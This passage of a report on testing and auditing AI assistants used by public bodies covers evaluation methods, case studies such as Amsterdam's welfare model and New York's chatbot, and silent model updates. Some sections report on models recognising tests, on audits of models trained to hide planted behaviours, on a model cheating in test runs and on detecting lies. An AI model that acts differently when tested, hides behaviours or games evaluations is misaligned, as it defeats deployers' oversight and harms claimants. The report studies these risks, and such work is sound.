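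The method also needs many runs. Estimating *p* by running each of 1,000 claims 100 times takes 100,000 runs, as many as the assistant would do in a year of real work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that Jones and colleagues usually avoided repeated runs by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful text. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The extra runs don't take more staff time, because a computer can count refusals once caseworkers have settled the right answers.

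The more serious problem is that the sample can leave out the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that the forecast works only if the test includes those inputs and the line stays straight beyond the test data. They used real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

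The same could easily happen with benefit claims. If one entitled claimant in 5,000 has a widow's pension from abroad, a test of 1,000 will most likely include none of them, but a year's claims will include about 14. The assistant could refuse all 14, and the ten highest test scores would show no sign of trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, retraining cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A deployer can't retrain a closed model, but it can ask its caseworkers for a list of odd cases and test those separately.

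Another method searches for rare failures using only outside access. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with a batch of random artificial prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each round, three rounds lead to behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to find prompts that made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method suits comparing two models better than filling in the office's form.

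### Errors in the test itself

Some offices will want to use simulated claimants, because real files contain personal data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated customer-service conversations with real ones and found that the simulated ones had substantially more words and messages. Like the simulated patients in the medical trial, simulated claimants may supply details that real ones leave out.

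Automated graders are another source of error. The office might use a second language model to judge thousands of the assistant's written reasons, though it doesn't need one to check whether the assistant recommended approval or refusal. Suppose 4% of the reasons are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 8.4% of all reasons (3.6% correctly and 4.8% wrongly), more than double the true error rate.

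*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for this with a set of cases that people have also graded. In the example, the office subtracts the false alarm rate from 8.4% and divides the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. This is 3.4% divided by 85%, or 4%. The corrected figure is sensitive to the estimated false alarm rate. If the office put that rate at 6% instead of 5%, it would get 2.9%. Human graders also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their errors carry into the corrected figure.

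Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to two different models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The office would run a similar risk if it used one correction for all claimants and the grader was less accurate on reasons written for second-language claims.

The wording of a test question can matter just as much. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models in twenty different ways whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model sometimes did hardly better than chance on another. An office that has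 tuned its grading question should therefore check it against human answers again if it changes the grader.

### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell that they are being tested. Twelve models reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Models may also register the difference between tests and real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

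A model's ability to recognise a test is harmless unless the model acts on it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. OpenAI reports that awareness of a test has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested.

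The danger is probably smaller for a benefits office than for those evaluators. There is no obvious reason for a model to approve more housing claims because a case looks like a test. But it might more reliably complete steps that someone could check, such as opening the income register before reporting the income as verified.

Using real cases is the best protection against the model recognising that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found GPT-5.2 reasoning about the oversight process in 62–76% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. When they replayed past conversations, the rate stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. An archive of genuine claims gives the office much the same advantage, provided nobody replaces the claimants' names with obvious placeholders. A silent run is better still, since its inputs are the real ones.

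### Would access to the model's internals help?

In 2024 many researchers thought testing from outside was not enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from outputs alone. A tester who can't separate the model from its filters can't tell which caused a result. They added that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. They wanted auditors to have the model's weights and internal signals, along with "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

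*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of outside testing. It treats the ability to query a system as the minimum an audit requires, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves, whatever is inside it. It leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. The successful teams found the objective through a small set of revealing training documents, so access to the data may have helped them at least as much as access to the model's internals.

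Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got a different result with 56 models that each had one planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary chat. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the tested model to continue. That tool worked entirely from outside, and no tool that read the model's internals did as well. But the outside tools lost much of their advantage on the models most thoroughly trained to conceal their behaviour. Having a model continue raw text also requires a direct connection to it, which the buyer of a finished benefits assistant doesn't normally have.

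Goyal and colleagues measured how much access, data and computing power each contribute to an audit, and the answer depended on the task.

| Audit task | What access to internals added |
|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between two groups | Little: it cut the error by 1–3 percentage points, while more queries usually cut it by 4–10 |
| Detecting answers that a developer had swapped | A lot: from yes-or-no answers alone, detection stayed at coin tossing however many there were |
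| Detecting lies by language models | A lot at first: 100 transcripts with one internal layer (AUROC 0.92) beat 3,000 without any (0.90) |

The first row is the most relevant to the benefits office, though its result comes from small classifiers trained on synthetic data. A gap in refusal rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, and testing more claims helps more than examining the model's internals. There is little reason to expect a large language model to be different.

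As the second row describes, the software company could trick the office by sending the test claims to a stronger model than the one it later uses for real claims. The office couldn't tell from the recommendations. A silent run on live claims makes this harder, because the company would have to keep using the stronger model for weeks and then switch at launch, when the office would have figures to compare.

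The lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, and their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, access to more of the model's internals made detection worse. A detector trained by someone else may therefore be of limited use in a benefits office, even if the model provider allows its use.

Access to the rest of the system is easier to get and often more useful. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list records of a system's tool calls among the things a deployer may hold. If these show that the assistant looked up last year's income limit, the office has found the cause of a wrongful refusal without looking inside the model. If the assistant had the right documents and still refused a valid but clumsily written claim, the office probably won't find the cause in the records.

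Deeper access is rare, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that it depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get deeper access could bargain for more data or computing power instead. The office could ask the software company for 100,000 free test runs, which would cost the company some money but wouldn't reveal any trade secrets.

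## What happened when deployers' assessments were checked against use?

Once the assistant is in use, the benefits office can check whether its forecast was right, as long as it wrote down something specific enough. Environmental planning has a much longer history of such checks. Most countries require developers to forecast the effects of a dam or a factory before they build it, and since the 1980s researchers have returned to some of the sites to compare the forecasts with what happened.

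### How environmental forecasts turned out

For *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), Wood, Dipper and Jones followed up 865 predictions for 28 British projects by visiting sites, interviewing people and reading documents. They could check only 488. For most of the others, nobody had collected the data, the wording was too vague, or the result depended on timing. Of the 488, 79% were accurate or nearly so, which is 44% of the original 865.

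Australian forecasts seem to have done worse. *Who's Assessing the Assessments* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2000) reports that R.C. Buckley reviewed 181 environmental impact statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate on average, and occasionally wrong by a factor of more than 100. A forecast of how much dust a mine will produce can miss by any amount, so random guesses would do far worse than 50%, and the article's comparison to flipping a coin is unfair to the forecasters.

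Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, worked back from 75 impacts that occurred at six projects in Western Australia. The developers had predicted 57% of them accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the remaining 14%. In the British sample, Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. Forecasters in both countries were thus fairly good at identifying impacts but less good at estimating their size. The benefits office will probably find the same with its FRIA. Its staff can list plausible harms in an afternoon, but nobody could check an entry of "likelihood: low" against what later happened.

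Forecasts for a benefits assistant can be checked within months, while those for a dam take decades. But the assistant's harms can be harder to detect, because wrongful refusals that nobody appealed don't show up in the office's records, whereas anyone can sample a polluted river.

Money is a problem in both fields. Ann Joyner, a planning consultant, told Canadian Consulting Engineer that most projects don't pay for follow-up studies. The magazine also reports that monitoring tends to be adequate where a permit or regulation requires it. Article 27 does not require an office to compare its forecast with what happened.

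In each of the four cases below, an organisation judged a system before or while introducing it, and there is some evidence of how accurate that judgement was. None of the four assessments is a FRIA or a Canadian AIA. The FRIA duty has not started, and the AIA for Canada's prototype pay assistant contains no error rate to compare with later results.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

This section includes Amsterdam's Smart Check because the city made a forecast about it, tested that forecast on real applicants and let journalists examine the results. Smart Check was not, however, a general-purpose model, and no supplier withheld information about it from the city.

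Smart Check scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. City staff trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can read, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

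The city did most of what a guide to impact assessment would recommend. It carried out a bias test and a human rights assessment, and got approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also dropped some variables, such as age, in response to feedback from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

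Before its welfare fraud model went live, Amsterdam ran it on about eleven months of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then gave less weight in training to past applications with real problems from non-Western applicants, and more weight to such applications from Western applicants. On the same test, the gap nearly disappeared.

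The City of Amsterdam then stated in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected applications better than a staff member could. The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications.

| What the city expected | What happened in the pilot |
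|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | More investigations |
| Better selection than by staff | About the same as staff |
| More equal treatment by nationality | The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others |
| More equal treatment on almost all other sensitive characteristics | Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city could have raised the threshold.

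The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in thirteen. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but a three-month pilot is short for testing whether error rates differ by sex.

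The result also depends on what counts as bias. The city tried to make the model wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it looked biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting by nationality had made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked. An office that writes "no group is at a disadvantage" in its FRIA should say which groups it compared and on what measure.

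Accounts of the pilot differ on how the city used the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process and that the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot lacked the control group the city needed to assess the model.

In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The model had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the project team had wanted about another year to refine it. Amsterdam went back to selection by caseworkers, but it isn't obvious that this left applicants better off, because according to the city's analysis caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

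Amsterdam had the code, the training data and a model it could read, far more than the benefits office will ever get from a model provider. It still got the direction of the bias wrong. Its staff could not have learned from inspecting the model how well it would perform on the following summer's applicants.

### New York's business chatbot

A much simpler test would have been enough to expose the problems with New York's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in 2023 on Microsoft's Azure AI platform to answer business owners' questions. The chatbot encouraged business owners to break the law. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found it advising landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 rent vouchers and telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot*.

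Officials knew a chatbot could embarrass a public body. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel at which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up a lawsuit over wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot. Kim said government could not lose that kind of trust "even one time". Still, his team treated concerns as something to work through rather than a reason to slow down. Rakesh Malhotra, whose firm Nuvalence worked on the tool, recalled that "How do we get to yes?" was the question in every conversation with the team.

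Neither remark includes the number of test questions or an error rate. "Not even one time" is an aim, and a language model that answers thousands of legal questions will almost certainly miss it. A forecast such as "wrong on 5% of questions about employment law" would have let the city decide whether to launch a tool with that error rate.

The city could have found these particular errors without access to the model. Its lawyers know whether a landlord may turn away voucher holders, and they could have written fifty such questions in a day or two. If the bot got a question wrong half the time, asking it five times would have had a 97% chance of exposing the error. The city was better placed than Microsoft to run this test, since it enforces many of these rules. It might have needed the supplier or the contractor later, to establish whether the bot had failed to find the right document or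 had found it and not used it.

The city left the bot online after the reporters published their findings. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The bot lasted almost two more years, until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, needed to close a budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported in January that he planned to end it and put its cost at around half a million dollars, though the city had not set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), but presented it mainly as an example of waste.

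The chatbot was a small part of a larger programme, also called MyCity, on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the programme was poorly managed, which makes it more plausible that the chatbot's problems came from the city and not from the model.

### Dutch schools and Microsoft 365 Copilot

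In the Netherlands, deployers lacked information that only the supplier had, and they got some of what they wanted by negotiating together. In 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, carried out a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that can draw on an organisation's internal documents and email. Much of the assessment concerned what happens to personal data, including data on Microsoft's own servers, and a school can't find that out by asking Copilot questions.

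SURF worked with SLM, the Dutch government's office for dealing with large software suppliers. According to de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, a post on Microsoft's Dutch website, the assessment helps both bodies buy technology for central government and education. The assessment was published in December 2024 and found four high risks. SURF advised school boards not to use Copilot for now and kept talking to Microsoft, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

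Nine months later the ratings had changed. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the work for SURF, lists two medium and nine low risks and credits measures Microsoft had taken. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that two of the four high risks became medium after extensive negotiations. No high risks remain on the list, so the other two must have dropped to low or disappeared. Microsoft concludes that organisations can now use Copilot responsibly and in line with EU privacy law. Privacy Company is more cautious and describes the result as "amber lights".

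The new ratings do not show that the first assessment was too pessimistic, because SURF's warning seems to have helped change the product. Environmental auditors have the same difficulty. Morrison-Saunders found 150 predictions for which no matching impact occurred, and in about a third of those cases the developer had taken steps that prevented it. An audit that marked all 150 as false would penalise the most useful predictions. The new ratings are also forecasts, and schools and universities would have to record what goes wrong with Copilot to show whether "medium" was right.

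Acting together helped in two ways. One specialist assessment served the whole sector, so no school had to pay for its own. The advice to wait went to every Dutch school board at once, which put many more Microsoft licences at risk than one customer's complaint would have. Microsoft may have planned some of the changes anyway, because its other European customers are subject to the same privacy law, but the timing suggests the pressure mattered.

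The UK's data protection regulator, by contrast, acted alone in assessing its own pilot of the same product, which had about 30 users. Its draft assessment (ICO, 2024) relies on Microsoft's published documents for information about data, privacy and security, and provides for a revision if the pilot goes well enough to extend. That plan is sensible, but the regulator had less control, if any, over what Microsoft disclosed than over the number of users.

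A shared assessment covers only what its members have in common, such as how Copilot handles documents in general. Each school still has to check for itself whether the folder with pupils' medical notes is open to all staff.

The benefits office could try something similar if fifty towns buy the same assistant. The towns could jointly refuse to sign until the software company breaks down its test errors by type and by language. The company would find this harder to ignore than a request from one town.

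### The UK government's GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) spent about three years gradually giving more people access to its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, before launching it. The chatbot uses the roughly 80,000 pages of guidance on the government's website to answer questions. Development began in 2023 using the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

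Nearly 70% of the people who tried the 2023 prototype found it useful, but GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the early tests also showed a clear need for better accuracy and safety. GDS kept working on the prototype instead of releasing it widely. That was probably the project's most important decision, because user satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot about maternity pay usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake.

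GDS defined six criteria for judging answers. One was groundedness, which means that a response strictly follows the government pages the system retrieved. GDS then expanded its tests with the public in stages.

| Stage | Who took part | What GDS measured |
|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 99 people in usability tests, 15 diary keepers, 576 survey respondents, among others | Success at timed tasks, experience over a week, and the quality of 1,084 question-answer pairs scored by reviewers |
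| App trial | 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks | Use inside the GOV.UK app |
| Launch, May 2026 | Signed-in app users who opt in | Use at scale |

The figures for the first two stages come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* reports that measured accuracy rose from an early 76% to 90% over the public pilots, which involved more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. GDS says in *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) that this testing gave it the confidence to make the tool more widely available.

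Some improvements would have been hard to make without real users. People often leave out facts that a model needs, as participants did in the British medical trial. GDS had the chatbot ask follow-up questions, which helped it answer 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and most users accepted the wait.

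After the launch, an outside body, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, tried the chatbot on tax questions. Its *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports lower accuracy than the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample. Both results can be true. If tax made up a tenth of all questions and the chatbot got only 60% of those right, it could still reach 90% overall by getting just over 93% of the rest right.

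LITRG also describes an answer that opened with a seemingly definite conclusion and only later suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold. A reviewer who read the whole answer might pass it, even though it would mislead a user who stopped after the first line.

Even at 90% accuracy, the app would give many wrong answers. It had 563,000 registered users at launch. If a tenth of them opted in and asked questions at the same rate as people in the app trial, they would ask about 235,000 questions in four weeks and get more than 20,000 inaccurate answers. Most of these would do little damage, and people who search the website alone also make mistakes. GDS could compare the two kinds of error because its usability tests gave people set tasks, and that comparison would be more informative than the accuracy figure.

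In August 2026, three months after the launch, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental. GDS had planned to extend it to the website later in the year.

### Releasing in stages instead of predicting

A deployer that releases a system in stages has to forecast only the next stage, and a wrong forecast does less harm. Suppose the benefits office first uses its assistant on 1,000 claims, 700 of them from entitled people. If the assistant wrongly recommends refusing 4% of the entitled people and caseworkers overturn one in ten of those recommendations, the office wrongly refuses about 25 people. At the same rates, it would wrongly refuse 2,520 over a full year. The office can also have a second caseworker decide all 1,000 claims again within weeks, and pay the 25 people who were wrongly refused.

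In one of Morrison-Saunders's projects, managers fixed a problem even though the forecast had been wrong. The developers of a small dam in Western Australia predicted that lampreys, which swim upstream to spawn, would get past it by crossing the land beside it. When managers saw that the lampreys weren't doing this, they filled cracks in the wall, smoothed its sharp corners and laid mesh to guide the animals. Later monitoring found that these changes worked. Across the six projects, managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response, including 18 that the forecasts had got wrong or missed.

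The dam's managers could see the lampreys failing to get past, but wrongful refusals are harder to see, so a stage of a rollout without rechecking only slows the launch. New York's chatbot was online for months before reporters tested it, and the city doesn't seem to have learned much in that time.

Early users may also differ from later ones. GDS ran its app trial through Apple's TestFlight system, so every participant had an Apple device and had agreed to try unfinished software. They are probably more comfortable with a chatbot than someone who would otherwise have phoned a helpline. Similarly, a benefits office that starts with online claims would learn little about paper claims.

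Small stages miss rare failures, as small tests do. If GDS had never seen a particular dangerous answer in 26,000 questions, that answer could still occur once in about 8,700. Some stages also harm people. Amsterdam's pilot worked as a staged release should, since the city found the problem and stopped after 1,600 applications, but by then it had investigated some applicants it should not have. The benefits office could reduce this harm by at first showing caseworkers only the recommendations to approve. Mistakes would then mostly cost the office money rather than harm claimants.

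Deployers must still assess a staged release, because the EU and Canadian rules cover even a small pilot that affects real decisions. But staging could make the first version of the form more modest and more useful. The form could give the number of claims in the first stage, the number that staff will recheck, and the error rate at which the office will stop, instead of a guess about the whole year.

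Some environmental researchers want to shift effort in the same direction. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) proposes shorter assessments that are just good enough, along with a charge on project developers that would help pay for managing what happens afterwards. It limits the proposal to countries that already have and enforce strong environmental laws. That condition matters for AI too, because a factory with a thin assessment must still obey legal limits on what it puts in the river, while Article 27 sets no limit on how many entitled people an assistant may refuse. Until a comparable limit exists, a shorter FRIA would save work without adding protection.

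### Which failures a better test would have caught

| Case | What the deployer could have tested | What it needed from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | More new applicants, with staff deciding the same cases in parallel | Nothing, since the city built the model |
| MyCity | A few dozen legal questions with known answers | Nothing to find the errors, possibly logs to explain them |
| Copilot | What it retrieves from a school's own files | How Microsoft handles personal data on its servers |
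| GOV.UK Chat | Accuracy by topic, and what users do after reading an answer | Nothing to measure accuracy |

In three of the four examples, the deployer could have found the main known problem by using its own staff and its own cases. Only the Dutch schools needed the supplier's help to find theirs. New York had the least excuse for not finding its problem. Amsterdam nearly caught its problem in time, but would have needed a longer trial in which the results did not affect applicants.

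These cases probably make outside testing look better than it is. Reporters and charities found several of the problems, and they can find only problems that are visible from outside. If a model had learned from repealed benefit rules and so was slightly harsher on one kind of claim, each office might see too few of those claims to notice, and the problem would go unreported and be missing from this section.

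## How long does an assessment hold when the model changes?

A forecast of the assistant's error rate holds only for the version of the model that the office tested. If the software company has pinned that version, the forecast may last a year or so, until the model provider retires it. Otherwise the model can change at any time without the office hearing about it. The forecasts about staff and consequences last longer, since losing the rent money does the same harm whichever model made the mistake. Still, a new model that writes more convincing reasons could lead caseworkers to overturn fewer of its mistakes.

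### Changes behind the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may train the model further or compress it to run more cheaply. It may also leave the model unchanged but change the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing of requests between models. For example, a stricter filter might block a claimant's letter about domestic violence, and the assistant would then assess the claim without the letter.

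Some changes are accidents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

Providers intend many model names to point to different models over time. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Google switched the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May. A pinned version, by contrast, is a fixed release that a customer can keep using until the provider retires it.

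A version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the version is pinned. In 2025 Google's *Gemini models* advised most production apps to use a specific stable model, since these "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Products built on 3.7 would have kept running, so a deployer might not have noticed the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's test runs, and an office that had tested only 3.7 couldn't tell whether that was better or worse than before.

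Properly pinned versions seem to be fairly stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities means something has changed, but doesn't show what. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which they tracked for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with about one change per service every two years, and small shifts did not trigger their alarm.

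One possible counterexample is *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which got opposite results from the same pinned version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026 and concluded that OpenAI had silently updated it. That conclusion rests on eight runs in each month, and an unnoticed difference in the researchers' own set-up could also explain the results. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine model providers lets anyone verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests, so outsiders can't settle the question.

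### How much notice providers give

Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*), Google and Microsoft, which also hosts other firms' models, publish rules or dates for retiring models.

| Company | Notice for a standard model | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the notice |
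| Google | Sets a date once a successor is out | Gemini 2.0 Flash ended on 1 June 2026, 103 days after the notice |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with a planned life of 18 months | Two versions of GPT-4o became GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |

Minimum notice periods are not guaranteed. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Providers can retire preview models much sooner, and Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

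Microsoft lets its customers choose whether a model upgrades when a new default appears, upgrades only at retirement, or never upgrades and stops working at retirement. The customer here is the software company, so the benefits office has to ask the company which setting it chose. The emails about retirement also go to the software company.

The software company then needs time to adapt its instructions to the new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one firm's first change of model took a couple of months. A structured method later cut this to a couple of weeks. If the software company needs two months and the provider gives 60 days' notice, the office has no time to test the result before the provider withdraws the old version.

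A model can also become unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A benefits assistant would probably run on a cheaper model, but a deployer that depended on one of the two could not have relied on its 60 days' notice. If its supplier had quickly switched to another model, the product would have kept working, but the deployer's assessment would have described a model no longer in use.

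### How much behaviour changes between versions

The best-known early evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* says this happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different. The result showed that a newer version can be much worse at a particular task, but both models are long out of date.

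Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more carefully. They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
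|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even where its average score rose. The shares of such questions are probably higher than a benefits office would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed. But the same pattern could still do harm in benefit claims. Suppose a new version lowers the assistant's error rate from 2% to 0.5% for the 60,000 entitled claimants who write in their first language, and raises it from 16% to 18% for the 10,000 who write in a second language. The overall rate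 falls from 4% to 3%, so the software company can truthfully announce an improvement, even though 200 more second-language writers a year get a wrongful recommendation.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, almost entirely because of formatting. When Xu and Wu ignored small formatting faults, the drop shrank to 0.04 points. A caseworker reading the answer might not care about these faults, but software that expects the word "approve" in a fixed place could fail.

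The size of the change also depends on the instructions the software company wrote. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search, a task that resembles the assistant's search for the right benefit rule. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 made 22.6% of previously correct judgements wrong. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 made 6.7% wrong with one set of instructions, and the other set caused larger losses for nearly all the models.

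Behaviour can change just as sharply under a model name that always points to the latest version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, in 20-turn conversations with another AI model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

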